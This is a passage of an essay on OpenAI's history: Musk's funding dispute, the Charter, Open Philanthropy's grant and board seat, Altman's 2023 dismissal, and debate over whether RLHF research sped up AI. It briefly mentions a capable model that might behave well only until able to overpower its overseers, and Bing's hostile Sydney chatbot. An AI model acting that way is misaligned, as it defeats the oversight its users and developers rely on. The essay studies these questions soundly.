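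The start-up worker's reply is the only one that addresses Hoffman's argument. If developers become careful when it matters, an early rivalry does little harm. Legg's 2009 plan for DeepMind relied on the same expectation. Hoffman's account of arms races gives a reason to doubt it, because developers are under the most pressure to hurry when they are close to winning.

Hoffman's essay also shows how little anyone could be sure of in 2017. He thought it less likely that the labs' methods would keep working, but that case fits later events better. Insiders were too optimistic. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years, and that by the end of August OpenAI would put an end to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an AI.

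### The need for money and the fight over control

In the same month, Sutskever and his colleagues argued that progress now came mainly from running very large experiments quickly, so a lab needed far more computing power than before to stay competitive. They said OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, have the best results in AI every year, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". They guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. The founders had started from the idea that many AIs of similar strength should hold each other in check. Eighteen months later, they were looking for exclusive access to a chip that would put them far ahead of everyone else.

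Donations on that scale seemed unlikely. In July, Brockman reported that Musk thought the non-profit had been right at first but might not be right any more. Musk had questioned the structure before the launch, suggesting an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit. The founders now agreed that they needed a for-profit company but argued over who would run it. Brockman understood Musk to want 50 to 60 percent of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people, leaving him with a quarter of the influence.

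On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to "create a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their own decisions, and had given up on the question of control because their shares seemed good enough. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. He wrote that they could either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying.

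By January 2018 some insiders thought the original plan might be backfiring. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He said that publishing its research anyway "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and use it at greater scale. Karpathy was talking about competition with Google, not safety, but the mechanism is the one Alexander had described. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it. Musk agreed with him and left OpenAI's board in February. That December Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google at zero unless it changed dramatically.

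### The Charter and the profit-making arm

In April 2018 Altman sent Musk the text of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. Its best-known clause deals with the danger Hoffman had described. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

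The promise is unusual for a company, but it is narrower than it looks. OpenAI decides which rivals count as value-aligned and how close they are to building AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The clause does not cover a developer that OpenAI distrusts, and the founders had started OpenAI because they distrusted Google. The Charter also commits OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge of capabilities, on the grounds that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to influence how AGI affects society. A lab that keeps both commitments must compete hard for years and then recognise when to stop, at the point when its staff and investors have the most to lose by stopping.

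Brockman had warned of the danger in a letter to Musk that January, writing, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and saying OpenAI must not join a down-to-the-wire race. He also wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and thought it was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. He called the moral high ground the lab's biggest tool, and listed trying to remain a non-profit among the ways to keep it.

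Fourteen months later OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019, OpenAI said that it expected to need many billions of dollars, had not managed to raise them as a non-profit, and feared that an ordinary company would mean giving up its mission. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold shares, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

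The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, and the rest of the protection depended on the board being able to overrule people who needed the money. Microsoft invested as early as 2019, according to Fortune (2026). In 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he was back within days. OpenAI has since restructured again. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a non-profit now controls a public benefit corporation, whose legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit, and owns shares worth about $130 billion.

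### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk started a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a source of private wealth. He asked the court to award up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and dismantle the profit-making company (Ruwitch, NPR, 2026). He told the court that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, but later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). He also said he would have accepted a small profit-making subsidiary at OpenAI, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog" (Quartz, 2026).

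According to OpenAI, Musk agreed in 2017 to a for-profit structure, demanded full control, tried to fold the lab into Tesla when the others refused, and sued to slow down a competitor. Notes from a call that September support the claim that he agreed to a for-profit structure. In them, Musk talks about moving from a non-profit to something "essentially philanthropic" but with the legal form of a company, and says they must not lose the moral high ground in the process. OpenAI is also the main source for the claims that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and that he talked about his children controlling AGI when they discussed succession.

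The most damaging evidence against OpenAI came from Brockman's private journal. In 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), he testified that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. That November he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they formed a company three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers read this as proof of a hidden plan. OpenAI reads it as Brockman declining to make a promise he might break, and points out that he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms. OpenAI's reading fits that sentence better, but it fits less well with another line in the same entry, where Brockman predicts that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

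The papers do not show that the fear of AGI was a pretence. Altman's early emails are weak evidence of his own beliefs, because he was writing to a possible donor known to fear AI. "Honest Thoughts" is better evidence, because its two authors risked losing both Musk and Altman by sending it. It also shows them worrying about an AGI dictatorship and about their shares in the same weeks. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

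On 18 May the jury, which had only an advisory role, found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late. Altman had emailed him the draft announcement of the for-profit company five years before the lawsuit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The Ringer (2026) quotes her as saying that substantial evidence supported the verdict. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The Decoder (2026) notes that the jury answered only questions about timing, so it never decided whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed the charity.

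## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and its seat on the board

In March 2017, six months before Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, another donor worried about AI, announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is now called Coefficient Giving, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy published its reasons when it made the grant, so readers can compare them with what happened.

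### What the funder hoped to get

OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) instead proposed $10 million a year for OpenAI to spend as it chose, combined with a partnership. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

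Open Philanthropy expected a few companies at the front of AI research to matter enormously, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk, so it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. Each year's payment equalled Elon Musk's entire 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute.

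Open Philanthropy's other main reason was that it found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. It thought a close relationship with OpenAI would help it understand and react to many possible situations, and preferred this to supporting research aimed at one particular scenario. Rozendal and colleagues later responded differently to the same uncertainty, by recommending more strategy research.

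Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, described the wider plan in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 percent, defining "transformative" as causing a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy planned to build up fields of professionals who would already have spent years on the problem when such AI arrived. Because history can't be rerun to see which interventions help, it would track the growth of these fields instead.

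Dewey was fairly confident about how to build the field of alignment, because machine learning departments already employed people with the right skills. He was much less confident about strategy, meaning what governments and companies should do as AI develops. No academic field combined the necessary knowledge of AI, geopolitics and the history of technology, and he said the funder was "not really sure how to build this field". The funder's strategy grants were scattered experiments, while its OpenAI partnership was already under way.

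### Risks and personal ties

Open Philanthropy discussed one disagreement with OpenAI. The founders had stressed distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might either reduce risk or increase it, since some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. OpenAI's later statements reassured it, and it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected that some might arise. The founders' private emails of January 2016 about becoming less open support that assessment.

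In the main text of the grant page, the funder did not discuss whether the money might speed up AI or make DeepMind less careful. Yet it listed Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* among its sources, and Dewey warned in his talk that developers who race have less to spend on safety. Karnofsky had also discussed competitive pressure with Tallinn in 2011, when he did not think it very relevant. The funder may have considered the danger but left it out of the page, which is only a summary and was reviewed by OpenAI's staff before publication. The funder also said it could not easily communicate all its thinking about the grant's size. Still, a reader in 2017 could not have learned from the page how the funder weighed influence over OpenAI against the harm of strengthening a competitor.

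Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers to judge which organisations led the field, so some of the expert advice behind the grant may have come from the recipient's own staff. The advice could still have been right, and OpenAI did turn out to be a leading lab, but the overlap made an independent check on the decision more important.

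### The board that dismissed Altman

Karnofsky was on the board in March 2019, when OpenAI set up its capped-profit company. He left in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic, a rival. Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Open Philanthropy's published terms did not mention a right to name Karnofsky's successor, so it is unclear how far the grant led to Toner's appointment.

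By November 2023 the board had six members. Fan and Nguyen, in a Harvard law journal, list them as Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora. On 17 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

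Several of the people involved later testified in Musk's lawsuit. Toner said the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about these concerns for about a year.

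Murati's evidence carries particular weight because she had worked to bring Altman back. She testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that he had not been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and told the court that his dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" (Quartz, 2026).

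Outsiders speculated that a frightening technical advance had prompted the dismissal. Toner denied this in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their reply makes the silence about the launch look less sinister, but Toner's more serious charge was that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

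The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors were not trying to stop a particular dangerous model, but the dispute was still relevant to safety, since directors cannot oversee safety work if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them about it.

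### Five days in November

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about why they had fired Altman. He feared that employees would leave in large numbers, and tried to hire Altman and Brockman to keep them from starting a new company or joining a competitor, Courthouse News reports. The company then announced that both would lead a new AI department at Microsoft.

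More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. When Murati tried to bring Altman back, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch. Sutskever also signed the letter, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

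On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor and Summers joined, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, as OpenAI announced when Altman returned.

The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. Microsoft could offer employees jobs and computing power, so nearly the whole lab could have continued under another owner. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff, while its former employees did the same work at Microsoft with less oversight.

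The board also made mistakes that better preparation might have prevented. WilmerHale found that it had acted quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. The board had not expected to destabilise the company. A documented case might have persuaded some employees and made it harder for Microsoft to dismiss the board as incompetent. But the board's main weakness was that the staff could leave together, and a documented case would have done less about that.

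### How much the money mattered

Open Philanthropy was one of OpenAI's major early donors. By comparison, Musk gave $38 million in all, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), and Open Philanthropy's three-year commitment covered the period when he withdrew. Defenders of the grant can point out that OpenAI existed before it and later raised far more, including $13 billion from Microsoft, which was more than 400 times the grant. But most of that money came years later.

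It is uncertain what OpenAI would have done without the $30 million. Other donors might have given more, or OpenAI might have turned to investors sooner, in which case the grant could have delayed the creation of its for-profit company. But secure funding lets researchers try more expensive experiments before they have to show results, so the grant may have sped up OpenAI's work a little. Nothing in the record shows that OpenAI would have failed without it.

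Critics have a better argument about reputation. When a leading funder of work on AI risk called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned", it gave people with similar worries a reason to consider working there. Open Philanthropy wanted some of this effect, since it hoped the partnership would make safety work more respectable and a better career. But employees who came for safety could also contribute to capabilities, and their presence could make the whole company look more responsible. The number of people who joined because of the grant is unknown, but it doesn't include Amodei and Christiano, who were already there.

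The seat may have mattered a great deal for control of OpenAI for a few days. If an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, the vote to dismiss him would probably have tied three to three. Investors in an ordinary company would probably not have given directors with so little financial interest the power to remove its chief executive. But these directors lost their power after using it, and Altman and Microsoft both ended up with more influence over the board than they had during the dismissal.

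The grant provided at most a temporary check on OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked there on preparing for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved her team and its Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, according to Piedmont Exedra. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that by 2026, most directors of the foundation meant to hold the company to its mission also sat on the company's board.

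### Checking the 2017 reasoning

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI could become very important. During the 2026 trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and ChatGPT had made it one of the best-known AI developers. Open Philanthropy was also right that an organisation at the frontier would have more direct influence than one that only studied risk. Both points were reasons to get close to OpenAI, but they also meant that any mistake about the company's direction would matter more.

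Open Philanthropy's confidence in OpenAI's leaders has held up much worse. The founders began fighting over money and control within four months of the grant's announcement. Toner and McCauley, who later oversaw Altman as board members, concluded that they could not trust what he told them.

Open Philanthropy also saw OpenAI's other income as an advantage, because it did not want to supply too much of any organisation's budget. But that income limited its leverage. Once OpenAI could raise billions, threatening to withhold $10 million a year would have achieved little, and influence depended on votes and the trust of other directors. To prepare for this, Open Philanthropy could have asked in 2017 for the right to name a successor to its board member, guaranteed access to information, or a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. The published terms include none of these. OpenAI might have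 refused them, but Open Philanthropy would then have learned how much control it was buying.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask at the end of the three years whether the partnership had produced concrete changes at OpenAI. Outsiders can hardly judge this, because board discussions are largely confidential. One Open Philanthropy employee reportedly said the board seat had led to good changes but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement.

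Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress, all else equal, was bad because it left less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall, and thought it took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also distinguished OpenAI's effect on the world from the effect of the grant, which had given Open Philanthropy a part in the company's early decisions. Later that year, in November, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

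## Alignment research that helped produce ChatGPT

While OpenAI's founders and funders argued over who would control the company, its alignment researchers developed a training method that made language models much easier to use. OpenAI later built ChatGPT with it. The researchers had intended the method as a first step towards controlling machines more capable than people. Whether their work backfired depends on how much it sped up AI development and how much it improved safety, and people who were there disagree about both.

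### How people's preferences train a model

The alignment method that helped produce ChatGPT is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages, not to do what a user asks. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which is better at following instructions.

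The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to users' requests. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the model produced four to nine answers to the same request, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The researchers used contractors' rankings of answers to about 33,000 requests to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. If answers A and B score a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead about 73 percent, and a two-point lead about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

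In the last stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained only to raise its score could drift into strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. Training maximised r − β log(p/q), where r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the model now gives its answer, q is the probability that the supervised model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

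RLHF trains a model to produce what a particular group of people prefer, which may differ from what is true or good for the user. The reward model correctly predicted the contractors' choices about 72 percent of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with one another.

### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, explained the reasons for it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge a model's actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train the model to take actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of actions they barely understand, and because a capable model might behave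 well only until it was strong enough to overpower them.

"Scalable oversight" is the task of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. By about 2018, researchers had three main proposals for it. In Christiano's "iterated amplification", many copies of a model that imitates people would work together on problems too hard for one person. In "debate", proposed by Geoffrey Irving, AI systems would argue against each other in front of a human judge. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed "recursive reward modelling", in which AI assistants would help people evaluate the next AI. He set out the wider research plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

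All three need a model that can learn from the judgements of a slow and expensive overseer. RLHF is the easy case, in which the overseer can read two answers and pick the better one. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought even the easy case was impractical, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. He wanted to get it working so people would start on the harder problems.

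### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The method first worked on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues calculated in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) that 5,000 human judgements took about five hours, or roughly $36 of work at the American minimum wage. This answered the objection about cost, at least for simple tasks. Dario Amodei and Shane Legg were among the co-authors, so people at both OpenAI and DeepMind shared the method from the start.

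Christiano had considered using artificial feedback from an algorithm, but his manager, Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. He then tried RLHF on a language model in mid-2017, with poor results. Irving joined OpenAI around that time and built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano had hoped to finish one by mid-2018.

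OpenAI was also making its models much larger in the same years. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, describes this in *What just happened?*. The first GPT model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving supported the strategy. He recalled that when his team could not get models to follow instructions, they decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy internally.

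Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over his team. The team improved RLHF on summarising text until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team, led by Ryan Lowe, then began applying it to products, and this work became InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike replaced him.

ChatGPT also descends from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning, was working on it by 2021. Ngo remembers him justifying it as alignment research, arguing roughly that models that can look things up will be more honest. The argument helped attract several researchers who cared about alignment. Another OpenAI researcher of the time, commenting on Ngo's history, recalls telling the people involved that it was obviously a bad argument.

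A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. OpenAI released it in November 2022. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which they thought made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

### What the InstructGPT result shows

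Ouyang and colleagues provided the most striking evidence of this work's commercial value. They found that training on human data made up for a hundredfold difference in model size. Their contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Ngo uses the result to argue that RLHF mattered far more than imitating good answers would have. He mistakenly adds that the larger model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, but the model that lost was plain GPT-3. The same chart includes a supervised 175-billion-parameter model, but only as the baseline for the others. InstructGPT had learned from both written examples and RLHF, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

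InstructGPT's answers beat those of the large supervised model about 73 percent of the time. That is a clear advantage for RLHF, but much less dramatic than beating a model a hundred times larger. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few well-chosen examples of following instructions.

The test favored InstructGPT in some ways. The requests came from people who were already using early versions of it, so they were better suited to InstructGPT than to GPT-3. The researchers repeated the test with requests written for GPT-3 and got similar results. The judges had also supplied the training data, so the model might have learned their tastes. A separate group of contractors had nearly the same preferences, though they came from the same hiring agencies.

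People's preferences also measure something narrower than ability. RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests until the researchers mixed some of the original web text back into the training. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, but it was no less biased on two standard tests. The researchers had mainly made an existing ability easier to use and more reliable, which is very valuable to a company that wants to sell it.

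### Irving at DeepMind

DeepMind was slower to take language models seriously. Hassabis and other senior scientists thought an AI would need something like a body and a world to learn in, so a team that Legg had founded trained AI systems to control characters in virtual worlds. In *What just happened?*, Ngo credits Irving with bringing about DeepMind's first substantial effort to build large language models.

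According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which Ngo relies on here, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2 but could not say so openly. He told his new colleagues that they had to do better, and reproduced "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. Hassabis had argued that words without experience of the world were of limited value. Irving replied that people have that experience, and that their writing captures much of what they learn from it.

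In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which the team presented as research on improving alignment. Hassabis had expected RLHF to be too simple to work, but later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo says the work was important for Gemini, Google's later family of models.

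Some people at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual approach, in which systems learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. A system trained on human writing starts with something like human concepts, whereas one trained only on reward may find any strategy that works. If they were right, speeding up language model development could make the world safer even if it brought AGI closer.

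Irving has since moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a post about the move, which Ngo quotes, he wrote that safety work inside the labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

### Ngo's charge

Ngo published this history in August 2026. He objects to a habit of reasoning he calls "pragmatic alignment" more than to any particular decision. Researchers accepted almost any argument that a piece of work would help AI go well, and almost never accused anyone of misusing such arguments. They justified scaling up models by saying that alignment research needed strong ones, RLHF by saying that scalable oversight needed it, and browsing by saying that it might make models honest. Ngo thinks someone who only wanted more capable AI, and could foresee what would work, would have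 done nearly the same things.

He also thinks the promised next step mostly never came. RLHF was supposed to lead to methods that let people check systems smarter than themselves. Instead, Anthropic replaced much of the human feedback with AI feedback. Its first paper described building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo points out that no such assistant existed yet, so the researchers had to build a capable product to have something to align.

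Ngo finds the defence that somebody else would have done it weaker in this case. People who said they were motivated by alignment had a large part in the ChatGPT-like systems at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Each group could say that the others would go ahead anyway, but the others had the same worries and were often former colleagues. Even if none of them could have stopped the technology alone, they might have slowed it down by agreeing among themselves.

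Ngo's inference about motives is less secure. He argues that anyone who preferred language models because they feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, and he sees all three labs' work on it as evidence that the safety argument was insincere. But the penalty in RLHF limits the optimisation by keeping the model close to one that imitates people, so someone could consistently fear strong optimisation and still want to study this weaker form.

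Ngo also criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size. He withdrew the claim after commenters pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

### Christiano's defence and Habryka's reply

Christiano still defended the work in 2023. He thought researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that they would struggle to interest others in its advanced failures before a basic version existed. Debate and similar proposals reuse parts of the work. An alignment community that avoided everything useful to companies would also have little experience making ideas work in practice.

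He thought the harm was small compared with these benefits. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, that companies had other ways to fix obvious faults, and that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He thought it unwise to try to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing a simpler tax system in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. He also argued that holding back progress makes a sudden jump more likely later. He guessed, in a footnote added afterwards, that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He put himself among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI in those years, but not among the top ten.

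Christiano wrote that, to count as alignment research, each RLHF project needs its own argument that it addresses an important way AI could fail.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he was "very confused" by the post's claim about the downside of this research. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Anthropic, which had many of the same people, was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half after GPT-3.

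Christiano thought the chat format and easy access mattered more than RLHF. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and the public had not noticed how good such models had become. People would have found out soon, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. He expected that a version trained on good example conversations instead would have had much the same effect. He named Schulman as someone else who would have used RLHF. Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Christiano thought he mainly wanted to make useful things. This did not convince Habryka, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held off if Christiano had argued against using RLHF.

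Two observations bear on what would have happened without RLHF. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. Another commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, which may decide whether a company is willing to release a product.

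The other was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile and erratic answers. Habryka thought it showed what happens to a product without RLHF. Ngo later used the same example and treated the absence of RLHF as a fact. Habryka had been more careful, because his source was a guess by Gwern, a well-known independent writer on AI. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. If so, Sydney is weak evidence about what a well-trained model without RLHF could have done.

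Christiano and Habryka then tried to quantify their disagreement. Christiano objected that if people credited ChatGPT and every other event they call decisive with $10 billion of investment each, the effects would add up to far more than the variation in AI investment. Another commenter pointed out that such effects can properly add up to more than the total, because if a company needs both its founders, each is responsible for all of it. Christiano's objection lost most of its force when Habryka explained that he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total AI investment a year, including spending inside companies such as Google. Christiano said he could probably accept the resulting increase of 2 to 5 percent.

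He estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF alone. Both estimates are guesses by well-informed people, and they cover only the lost time. Habryka worried more about Google and Microsoft, which seemed to him less careful than the labs that had led until then, and he expected regulation to be much harder once both had committed themselves to AI.

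Christiano made two concessions that matter more than the numbers. He thought the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they helped train large language models, and that it had little to do with RLHF. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed that training. Christiano also admitted that he had been far off in expecting debate and related methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on other approaches.

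Thinking harder probably would not have prevented the second mistake, because it concerned how models of different sizes would behave. The commercial value of RLHF was easier to foresee. Habryka says he had been telling people for about two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He also says Christiano had doubted that the effect would be so large. He acknowledges that he may misremember the details.

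### Marks's reply and Ngo's answer

Sam Marks leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, so he does the kind of work Ngo criticises. In a comment on *What just happened?*, he said he chose projects in a similar way to Christiano, and agreed that he should change course if Christiano's decisions had made things worse. But he did not think Ngo had shown that they had.

Marks argued that alignment research has basically unavoidable commercial side effects. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures, such as ignoring what the user meant. Even research on the deepest problems would probably make today's models behave better and therefore sell better. We therefore can't conclude much from finding that alignment research sped up AI until we also assess what that research achieved.

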